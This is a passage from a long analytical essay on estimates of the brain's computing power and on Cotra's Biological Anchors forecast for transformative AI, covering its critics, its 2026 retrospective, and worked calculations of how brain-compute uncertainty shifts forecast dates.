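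Most of the experts Carlsmith asked nevertheless thought that the brain erases far more bits than the number of FLOP needed to match it. One group estimated that cells and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the physical minimum energy for each bit they handle. If this were true of the whole brain, 20 watts would be enough for only about 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second. Michael Frank, an expert on reversible computing, was less sure, because nobody knows enough to rule out that some processes in the brain are close to reversible. Carlsmith agrees with the majority, but he notes that their best arguments are about the brain's hardware and don't depend much on Landauer's principle.

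Carlsmith discusses the fourth method, based on communication, only briefly. The research group AI Impacts estimated how much signal traffic passes between the brain's neurons. It then took the ratio of FLOP/s to traffic in a few computers and applied it to the brain, which gave between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This method has the advantage of including communication, which FLOP/s leave out, but there is no obvious reason why brains and computers should have the same ratio. Carlsmith did not check the estimate.

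### How far to trust the probabilities

Carlsmith's two probabilities are personal judgements about all this evidence. If 10^15 FLOP/s is only somewhat more likely than not to be enough, there may be almost a 50 percent chance that performing the brain's tasks takes more. His 10 percent threshold is 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times higher.

Carlsmith interviewed people who were willing to talk, whom other experts recommended, or who had some connection to his professional circle, and he suspects that this favoured lower numbers. The experts' opinions on different questions also tend to be correlated. Someone who thinks simple models of synapses are good enough usually thinks the same about branches and learning. If that view is wrong, several estimates in the table would be too low at once, so the possible errors Carlsmith lists can't be treated as independent risks that average out.

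The case for high numbers has become a little stronger since 2020. Carlsmith calculated that giving every neuron its own copy of Beniaguev and colleagues' network would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but he gave the result little weight, partly because it relied on a single unpublished study. The same laboratory has since published that work, and its newer networks for human neurons lead to a similar total. Both totals are the computing power needed for one way of imitating neurons, so they justify slightly raising the 10 percent probability he gave to high numbers, but not changing his central estimate.

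Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has as much memory and bandwidth as it needs. In 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000, so ten of them could supply 10^15 FLOP/s for $100,000. But storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses takes 100 terabytes, and ten V100s have only about a third of a terabyte. Storing all the synapses would take around 3,000 V100s, which together supply 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Memory would therefore determine the size of a computer built from these chips, and most of its computing power would go unused unless it ran many copies of the brain at once.

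### Cannell's argument from efficiency

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, emphasized this point about memory in 2022. He calculated that one graphics processor could do the brain's arithmetic but had less than a thousandth of the memory, so a developer would need about 1,000 processors to run a brain-sized model and could then run about 1,000 copies of it. His main claim was that the brain is already close to the physical limits of efficiency for a machine of its size and speed.

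Cannell first estimated the power needed for the brain's wiring. The brain has about 10^9 metres of it, or 10^18 nanometres, carrying perhaps 10 bits a second. By his reckoning, sending a bit reliably along an ordinary wire takes about 10^-19 joules per nanometre, so the wiring needs about one watt. He then assumed that the synapses do 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second, each about as precise as 8-bit arithmetic. A device that multiplies by letting charged particles through needs around 100,000 of them to reach that precision, which takes about 10^-15 joules per multiplication. That adds between 0.1 and 1 watt. Since the brain uses 10 to 20 watts, Cannell concluded that it is within about a factor of ten of the minimum power physics allows.

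If he is right, the energy limit is much tighter than Landauer's principle suggests. If each multiplication takes 10^-15 joules, 10 watts would power only 10^16 of them a second. This number depends heavily on precision. With each bit removed, a multiplication takes a quarter of the energy, so at 5 bits, which is closer to the measurements of real synapses, the limit would be about 6 × 10^17 a second. The limit also applies only to multiplications. If a synapse does something else that is easy for molecules and hard for a digital computer, imitating it could take far more FLOP/s than this.

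Cannell estimated up to 10^15 operations a second in much the same way as Carlsmith, by multiplying the number of synapses by a spike rate and a few operations per spike, so his figure gives little independent support to Carlsmith's. The energy calculation shows that the brain has enough energy for this many operations, but not that they are the right ones to count.

Critics also questioned the physics. One pointed out that an ordinary network cable can carry 10 billion bits a second over 100 metres with 2 to 5 watts at each end. The cable uses 20 to 50 times less energy per bit per nanometre than Cannell's figure for reliable signalling, so his wire may not represent a physical limit.

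Cannell argued that if the brain is near the limit of efficiency, human-level AI will become feasible only near the end of progress in conventional chips, and will have to work much like a brain. But a brain can be very efficient at its own operations and still do more of them than a task requires. It recognises a picture in about a tenth of a second. Its slow neurons have time for only a dozen or so steps in sequence, so it has to do a great deal in parallel. A chip can do millions of steps in that time and may be able to use methods that evolution could never have tried. An AI system also doesn't have to match the brain's energy use. Each of Cannell's 1,000 copies would use about a kilowatt, roughly 100 times as much as a brain, and the electricity would still cost far less than a human worker's wages.

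## The Biological Anchors forecast and its record

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, based her Biological Anchors forecast on his brain estimate. By early 2026, the forecast's median date of about 2050 looked much too late to most people who expected current methods to succeed. Anyone using a brain estimate in another forecast needs to know whether Cotra was wrong about the brain or about something else.

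### Dates from hardware alone

Moravec and Kurzweil had based their dates only on the computing power needed to run a human-level AI. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec put the brain at about 10^13 calculations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. About ten years later he raised the figure to 10^14 and expected cheap machines to match it in the 2020s. Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to be that fast by about 2020, and machines to pass as human in conversation by 2029.

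Hardware met Moravec's original target ten years early. At 2020 prices, Nvidia's V100 supplied about 10^13 FLOP/s for each $1,000. Yet no AI system of 2020 was close to human level, which fits the objection that software is the harder part. A defender could reply that the brain does more than 10^13 calculations a second. By Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power, matching it with V100s would still have cost $2 million.

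### From running compute to training compute

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how many FLOP it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI) with the methods of 2020. She used the term for AI that would raise the world economy's growth rate from about 3 percent a year to roughly 30 percent.

Cotra started with a central brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s and multiplied it by ten, because the AI designs of 2020 seemed cruder than the brain's. This gave 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second", the amount of experience a person gets in a second. The factor of ten is a judgement, with some support from Paul Christiano, who compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the machines typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. Cotra allowed for a model about a thousand times larger or smaller than her central figure.

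Cotra next estimated how many parameters, the values adjusted in training, the model would have. Most neural networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Cotra thought that 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would be enough, since people read about four words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. A model that runs on 10^16 FLOP/s would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Her central estimate was 3 × 10^14, which is within the usual range for the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time.

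Larger models need more training data. Cotra used a formula that she had fitted to existing systems:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

*F* is the running compute per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* and α describe how the number of training examples grows with the size of the model, and her central values were about 1,700 and 0.8. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, that comes to 6.5 × 10^14 examples, or about two per parameter. *H* is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds that each example takes. If it is one year, the total is

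10^16 × (3.2 × 10^7) × (6.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

Her median for this case was 10^38. The medians for shorter horizons don't match the simple product as closely, because she gave each term a range of values.

The brain estimate enters this formula twice. If it is ten times higher, each subjective second takes ten times as much computation. The model also has ten times as many parameters, which need 10^0.8, or about 6, times as many examples. The computation required for training therefore rises about 60-fold.

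### The length of a training example

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to a system makes it better or worse. Feedback is immediate for a model learning to predict the next word in a text, but it might take years for one learning to run a company.

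Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly AI systems learned. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, on 400,000 years of play. She thought that transformative AI would have to pick up new skills about as quickly as a person does, and that researchers would have to train a model to learn this well because they were unlikely to write such a learning method by hand. Evolution did something similar to animals, and comparing how well two animals' brains worked took a generation, typically months or years.

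This could also explain why AI had made so little progress at learning to learn. Cotra calculated that training a model to master an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the model were only a tenth the size of a mouse's brain. That would have cost $200 million in 2020, and nobody had a good reason to spend so much on it.

She also had reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward a model for behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A long piece of reasoning consists of short steps, and a model could learn each step separately. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's Dota 2 program, for example, beat professionals with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around 20 minutes.

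If a system needs examples of many lengths, the average horizon depends on how quickly the long ones become rare. Cotra tried a simple rule in which a fixed share of the training goes to one-second examples, the same share of what is left goes to ten-second examples, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent. She had no good way to choose between them, so she divided the possibilities into three ranges and gave each a weight.

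### Lifetimes, genomes and worms

Three other anchors do not use those ranges. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does by age 32, which is 10^24 FLOP (10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds). Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI systems were already using far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

The genome anchor keeps the running compute of 10^16 FLOP/s and a horizon of years, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. The reasoning is that evolution searched through small genomes that build large brains, rather than through brains directly. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. If they could, training a model to learn new video games would have cost less than $3 million, and someone would probably have done it.

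For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the computing done by all animals since the first neurons. Nematodes, a group of tiny worms, account for most of the total because there are so many of them. She assumed 10^21 animals alive at any time, each doing about 10,000 FLOP/s, for a combined 10^25 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
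|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing up to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized running compute, genome-sized parameter count | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10^38 | 15% |
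| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The first five anchors, with 80 percent of the weight, depend on the estimate of the human brain's computing power. Their medians still differ by ten orders of magnitude, so most of the spread comes from Cotra's assumptions about training.

She made one adjustment on economic grounds. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much computing, or a little more, were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28. The other anchors changed much less.

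### When someone could afford it

To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra projected three trends. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to double about every two years after that until it approached 1 percent of the largest economy's output. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until the total saving reached a limit of between 100-fold and 100,000-fold. For the medium-horizon anchor, the three trends together would increase the effective computing available to the largest training run about 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

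*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the report by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. The last figure is not higher partly because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required more computation than the evolution anchor. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, her own overall median was 2050 until she moved it to 2040 in August 2022.

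In Cotra's model, trends continue at the same pace however capable AI becomes. Her colleague Tom Davidson dropped this assumption in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. In his model, AI that can do some of the work of research speeds up progress in chips and algorithms, and its profits attract more investment. He measured the progress still needed in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. He guessed that effective compute would have to grow 100-fold for AI to go from automating 1 percent of tasks to 20 percent, and another 10,000-fold to reach 100 percent. The second stage would take about three years, because AI would speed up its own development. Davidson's median date was in the early 2040s, about ten years earlier than the median from Cotra's model.

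### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* in December 2021. He pointed out that nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because computers and brains use power too differently for one to show how much the other needs. He thought the same was true of computation. He also argued that this kind of forecast had a bad record, starting with Moravec's.

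The evolution anchor is the easiest to criticize. In Alexander's summary of the argument, scientists working in laboratories and worms eating one another are "such different methods for designing things" that one can't be used to estimate the other. In Yudkowsky's essay, a dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy answers that its model already accounts for better algorithms by halving computing requirements every two to three years, and that the forecast isn't very sensitive to this adjustment. Yudkowsky responds that the important advances are new methods, which don't bring a steady percentage improvement each year.

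Holden Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy's work on AI, objected in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism concerned assumptions about AI development that the report explicitly did not make. Elsewhere he agreed with critics about most of the specific weaknesses they had found, but still thought the method useful for "bounding, not pinpointing" the date.

The bounding argument works best for evolution. By Cotra's estimate, training AlphaStar took less computing than the world's animals did in one second of evolutionary history. AlphaStar played StarCraft extremely well, but if AI training were no more efficient than evolution, it should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Training must therefore be vastly more efficient, at least for some skills. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that training and evolution use computing very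 differently. It also supports the bound, because it makes 10^41 FLOP look like more than enough. Cotra gave a 90 percent chance that this amount or less would do.

Such a high upper bound does little to narrow down when AI will arrive. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lowered it to 2 × 10^40 by starting from the sunlight that reaches the Earth and assuming that living things turn energy into computation about as efficiently as a human body does. This fivefold reduction makes little difference because the other anchors are thousands or trillions of times lower. The method needs the middle anchors to give a median date, and Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to those. A trained network might need much more or much less computing power than a brain, and in 2020 Cotra had little evidence to show which.

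### The report card

Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, where he argues that Cotra was right about most things her critics doubted. AI did improve mainly because developers used more computing power, and progress was fairly smooth. He blames the forecast's late date on an underestimate of how fast effective compute would grow. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by about 600 and the second by about 140,000.

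The observed numbers come from a February 2025 report card on Davidson's model, in which John Crox used Epoch AI's data. Crox's own figures differ somewhat from Alexander's. In the table, the assumed growth in physical compute is the assumed total divided by the assumed growth from algorithms.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| **Alexander, on Cotra and Davidson** | | |
| Physical compute | 2.8 | 3.6 |
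| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| **Crox, on Davidson** | | |
| Physical compute | 1.9 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.5 | about 12 |

Alexander gives 3.6 as both the assumed growth in effective compute and the observed growth in physical compute, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. Crox puts the assumed growth in effective compute at 2.5, which matches Cotra's trends for the years after 2025. But Cotra expected faster growth before then, so 3.6 could be an average over both periods. Whichever figure is right, effective compute grew much faster than either forecaster expected.

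The difference matters more for explaining the error. By Alexander's numbers, Cotra and Davidson were close on physical compute and wrong mainly about algorithms. By Crox's numbers, Davidson underestimated both by a factor of more than two. Cotra deserves some credit for her spending forecast. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median participant expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost an estimated $400 million, which is proportionally much closer to Cotra's $1 billion.

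Cotra had warned that algorithms were the part of her model she had studied least. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly improve their results on a task that no system can yet do. Even without this adjustment, the paper's trend is only about a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Alexander explains that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

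Two critics had noticed the problem early. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned the weak evidence on algorithms in passing, while arguing that the forecast depended on computing continuing to get cheaper. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted faster algorithmic progress. He also objected that Cotra used single values instead of ranges for important trends, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

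### Was the requirement wrong too?

Alexander writes that Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030, but omits that Crox also cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Epoch's faster growth rates alone moved the date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower compute requirement alone moved it to 2032. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox's figure of 2030 is a mean over several scenarios.

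Crox based the new requirement on what AI systems could already do, not on biology. He estimated that the best systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, then used Davidson's guess about how much additional effective compute it would take to reach 100 percent. He admitted that the 2.5 percent is hard to support with data, and he considered anything from 1 to 10 percent plausible. His estimate still uses evidence from actual AI systems, which Cotra mostly lacked in 2020.

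A rough calculation with Alexander's numbers also suggests that the anchors were too high. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year would bring the largest training runs to the equivalent of about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is more than the lifetime anchor's median, a hundredth of the short-horizon median, and less than a hundred-thousandth of the medium-horizon median. AI has not made the economy grow by 30 percent a year, so this does not directly contradict Cotra. But if AI becomes transformative in the next two or three years, it will have needed far less than the 3 × 10^34 FLOP of her most heavily weighted anchor.

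Alexander thinks the choice of anchor hardly matters, since the high and low ones cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same date as the average. This agreement does not show that the medium-horizon anchor is right. He also treats the short-horizon anchor as ruled out, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and is not yet transformative. But Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a model learns from, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, one of the shortest horizons possible, and they can now complete software tasks that take a person a day. This is limited evidence for short horizons, because developers also train models on longer tasks.

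The estimate of a threefold annual gain from algorithms may be too high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each input, with a two- to threefold saving. It attributes less than 1.5-fold to five other well-known changes combined, and perhaps another twofold to remaining tricks of the same kind. Together these save at most ninefold, or two years of progress at threefold a year. The post also discusses other sources of progress, such as methods that let models handle longer texts, so ninefold is not its total. But if algorithms improved more slowly than Epoch AI estimates, faster growth in effective compute explains less of Cotra's error. The systems of 2026 would have reached their abilities with even less effective compute, so her requirement would look even more excessive.

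None of this evidence, including Alexander's, shows whether the brain estimate was too high. The requirement also depends on the factor of ten for cruder designs, the number of parameters, the amount of data per parameter and the horizon, and an error in any of these could have made it too high. An error in the horizon alone could account for several orders of magnitude.

### Did the method fail?

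In a reply to Alexander on LessWrong, an online forum, one writer argued that the method had failed and not just one of its numbers. Multiplying rough guesses can work well because their errors partly cancel. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two typically give a result wrong by a factor of about five. But this requires every guess to be roughly right. Averaging several anchors helps only if each is a sensible estimate of the same thing, and the writer thought that a total coming mostly from worms should have made everyone suspicious of the rest.

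The criticism about worms is fair, but the evolution anchor had only 10 percent of the weight, and a flawed upper limit doesn't invalidate the other anchors. Yudkowsky identified a more serious problem. Cotra could measure past prices and spending, but she had no measurement that connected how much computing a brain does to how much training an AI system needs.

The reply also objected that the forecast left out a new way that AI had started to improve. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, so a model can do better on a hard question by using more compute while answering it. The reply estimated that GPT-5 took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the one before. On this view, Yudkowsky was right to expect a new method that would make the old trend a poor guide.

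Alexander accepts that 2024 brought a visible change but thinks it was too small to explain an error of this size. A commenter on the LessWrong reply argued similarly that the new method gave developers about two years of progress almost for free, but that the cost of longer reasoning soon exceeds the cost of paying a person. So far, developers are finding more computing power for longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

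Reasoning at answer time also weakens the link between the brain estimate and the training requirement. Cotra assumed that a model uses a fixed amount of computing per subjective second and derived its size and training data from that amount. A small model that reasons for an hour can use as much computing on a question as a much larger model that answers at once, but takes far less computing to train. If long reasoning can make up for size, an AI system could use as much computing as a brain when it runs, without the amount of training that her formula requires.

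Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has said that he went through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changed the values he disagreed with and got a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, the forecaster must be starting from intuition and filling in the numbers afterwards. Kokotajlo agreed that intuition plays a central role, but said working with the model had changed his. His experience suggests that the model could have produced a much better date in 2020, but only for someone who already had better judgement about its inputs.

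## How uncertainty about neural detail moves a forecast date

Kokotajlo and Cotra got dates about 20 years apart from the same model because they disagreed about several inputs at once. A short calculation shows how much of such a gap the brain estimate could cause by itself. If the compute available for training grows *g*-fold a year, then every extra factor of ten in the requirement delays the date by

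1 ÷ log10(*g*) years

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the compute required delays the forecast date by 1.8 years. The delay is about 1.0 year at the observed growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, and 6.6 years if hardware doubles in speed every two years and nothing else improves.

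### From four brain estimates to dates

To turn these delays into dates, the calculation needs a starting point and a requirement. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor, the medium-horizon one, had a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, given a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. That is 11.5 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, so at 3.6-fold growth the date is

2020 + 11.5 × 1.8 ≈ 2041

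With 2.5-fold growth, the rate Cotra's trends imply after 2025, the same calculation gives 2049, close to her published median. The simple version therefore captures most of what her model did.

A higher estimate of the brain's computing power raises the estimated compute needed to train a human-level model, but forecasters can disagree about how much. If the number of training examples stays the same, a model that takes ten times as much compute to run also takes ten times as much to train. Larger models generally need more data, though. If the number of parameters and the number of examples both grow in proportion to running compute, training compute grows with the square of running compute, so a tenfold increase in the brain estimate raises the training requirement by a factor of 100. Cotra's formula gives a factor of about 60.

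The table gives the date for each brain estimate under both assumptions. "Hardware" means a doubling every two years and no other progress.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Proportional, 3.6-fold | Proportional, 10.7-fold | Proportional, hardware | Squared, 3.6-fold | Squared, 10.7-fold | Squared, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2037 | 2029 | 2083 | 2033 | 2027 | 2070 |
| 10^15 | 2041 | 2031 | 2096 | 2041 | 2031 | 2096 |
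| 10^17 | 2044 | 2033 | 2110 | 2048 | 2035 | 2123 |
| 10^21 | 2051 | 2037 | 2136 | 2062 | 2043 | 2176 |

The range that Carlsmith found plausible, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, spans a factor of 10,000. At 3.6-fold annual growth, moving from the bottom of the range to the top delays the forecast date by 7 years if training compute is proportional to running compute, and by 14 years if it rises with the square of running compute. At 10.7-fold annual growth, the delays are 4 and 8 years. Even 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was probably more than enough, delays the date by only 6 to 12 years relative to 10^15 FLOP/s at the faster rate.

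The growth rate matters at least as much. Raising it from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold makes the date for 10^15 FLOP/s more than nine years earlier. To move the date as far while keeping growth at 3.6-fold, a forecaster would have to lower the brain estimate by a factor of several hundred under the squared assumption, or by more than 100,000 under the proportional one.

Giving branches to the neurons in IBM's cat-scale model would have multiplied its computation by about 100. If human-level AI needed that detail too, by the same arithmetic it would arrive two to seven years later at the two faster growth rates, and 13 to 27 years later with hardware progress alone. The longer delay with hardware alone may be why detail seemed so important when Moravec and Kurzweil were forecasting from hardware trends.

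These differences do not depend on whether Cotra's anchor was right. If 3 × 10^34 FLOP is 1,000 times too high, every date in the 3.6-fold columns becomes about five years earlier, but the gaps between the rows stay the same.

### If growth slows

The gaps do widen if compute grows more slowly, and there are reasons to expect that it will. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. The supply of chips is growing at half that rate. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023.

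If both trends continued, the largest training run's share of the chip supply would double each year, so a share of 1 percent would reach 64 percent in six years. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so the growth of training runs will eventually have to slow towards the growth of the supply. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in the supply is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

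At 10.7-fold growth since 2020, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is 5.3 orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon anchor. The next table starts from these figures and assumes that training compute is proportional to running compute.

| Growth in effective compute from 2026 | Years per factor of ten | Date for 10^15 FLOP/s | Years between 10^13 and 10^17 |
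|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold: no slowdown | 1.0 | 2031 | 4 |
| 7.5-fold: chip supply 2.5-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 1.1 | 2032 | 5 |
| 2.5-fold: chip supply only | 2.5 | 2039 | 10 |
| 1.49-fold: performance per dollar only | 5.8 | 2057 | 23 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's figure for the yearly growth in computing power per dollar spent on AI chips. It assumes that spending stops growing and algorithms stop improving.

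A slowdown in chip growth alone makes little difference to the forecast date as long as algorithms keep improving threefold a year, and they may be improving faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. Combined with 2.5-fold growth in the chip supply, a tenfold gain would make effective compute grow 25-fold a year. Raising the estimate of required compute by a factor of ten would then delay the forecast date by less than nine months. Better measurements of algorithmic progress would therefore help forecasters more than better measurements of chip sales.

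The brain estimate matters most if growth is fast now and slows sharply before the requirement is met. Suppose effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until 2030, and after that only hardware improves, doubling every two years. A brain estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s then gives 2029, just before the slowdown. The other three estimates give 2038, 2051 and 2078. For a forecaster who expected this pattern, replacing simple neurons with ones that have detailed dendrites would move the arrival of AI from a few years away to several decades away.

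### Mean and median dates

A forecaster who is unsure about neural detail has a range of possible dates and must choose a number to report, such as the median or the mean. The median is the date that human-level AI is equally likely to arrive before or after. The mean, which is the average of all the dates weighted by their probabilities, can be much later than the median if there is a small chance of a date very far in the future.

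Suppose a forecaster's probabilities for the brain's computing power form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10^15 FLOP/s, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The forecaster then assigns a 5 percent chance to the brain's abilities depending on individual molecules, and moves that much probability to Markram's figure for a molecular simulation, 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. That figure is 14.6 orders of magnitude above the centre of the curve. At 3.6-fold annual growth, with training compute proportional to running compute, the date it implies is 26 years later than the date implied by the centre.

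The mean date moves by 5 percent of 26 years, or about 16 months. The median brain estimate rises only from 10^15 to about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which delays the median date by three months. If the requirement rises with the square of the brain estimate, the mean date moves by more than two and a half years and the median date by less than six months.

The difference grows with more extreme estimates. If the forecaster replaces Markram's figure with the 10^43 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for the random behaviour of single molecules, the mean date moves by two and a half years, but the median still moves by three months, because it depends on how much probability lies beyond it, not on how far beyond. If the 5 percent stood for "never", the mean would be infinite.

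Published forecasts have the same shape. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Eli Lifland's forecast, which does not use a brain estimate, had a median of January 2030, a 10th percentile of June 2027 and a 90th percentile of October 2070. The 10 percent of outcomes after October 2070 move his mean at least four years later, while the outcomes before January 2030 move it less than two years earlier, because none can come before the forecast itself. His mean is therefore at least two years later than his median.

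Which number is more useful depends on the decision. A government that wants rules in place before human-level AI arrives should look at the early dates. In the bell-curve example, moving 5 percent of the probability to molecular detail delays the 10th percentile by less than six weeks. Anyone who argues that the cell's complexity leaves plenty of time would have to show that molecular detail is probably needed, because a small chance that it is needed hardly changes the early dates.

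### When a simulation should change a forecast

A simulation that performs tasks gives an upper bound on the computing power those tasks need. If a simulated human brain could write software and pass examinations in real time on 10^18 FLOP/s, those tasks would need no more than that. The forecaster would then remove everything over 10^18 FLOP/s from the bell curve above, which includes the 5 percent for molecular detail. At 3.6-fold growth, the median date would move about six months earlier and the mean almost two years earlier. A successful simulation would therefore do more to rule out very late dates than to change the central forecast.

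The bound would apply only to the tasks the simulation performed, and only to the compute needed to run a system. A team that copied its wiring from a scanned brain would not have trained anything, so its success would not show how much compute training takes. That success would open a second route to human-level AI, whose date would depend on progress in scanning.

The simulation itself must also produce the behavior. In the digital sphinx, a trained network produced most of it, so a team should check that its own model fails when the wiring is wrong.

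A simulation that matches only the brain's number of neurons gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the computing needed for human-level AI. It shows how much computing it takes to update that many model neurons, but not how those updates relate to the brain's abilities, which is what forecasters want to know. The result can still change a forecast of brain emulation, because it shows that a computer can hold and run a model of that size.

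A failed simulation is usually weak evidence that brains need more computing than the model used, because the model may have had enough detail but the wrong data. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that point neurons are detailed enough. Since nobody has measured the synaptic strengths, a simulation with point neurons would fail perhaps 95 percent of the time even if point neurons were detailed enough, and perhaps 99 percent of the time if they weren't. After a failure, the forecaster should lower the probability from 50 percent to 49.

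Better data would make a model's failure more informative. If researchers had measured every synaptic strength, a model with enough detail might fail only 20 percent of the time. A failure should then lower the probability that the model has enough detail from 50 percent to 17 percent. Researchers will probably get such data first from worms and flies, because their brains are small enough to measure thoroughly.

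The failure of CerebroSim, the simulation of 86 billion neurons with random synapses, should not change a forecaster's brain estimate. A brain model with random synapses would be useless whether or not its neurons were detailed enough. Similarly, a language model has random weights before training and writes gibberish, even though it already does as much arithmetic for each word as it will do afterwards. Training alone fixes the gibberish, so the gibberish is not evidence that language needs more computing. A brain simulation with ten times as many random synapses should not change the estimate either.

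A single working system is enough to establish an upper bound on the computing power needed for human-level AI. Failed simulations cannot establish a lower bound, however many there are, because that requires an argument that covers every possible program.

### The computing power of working AI

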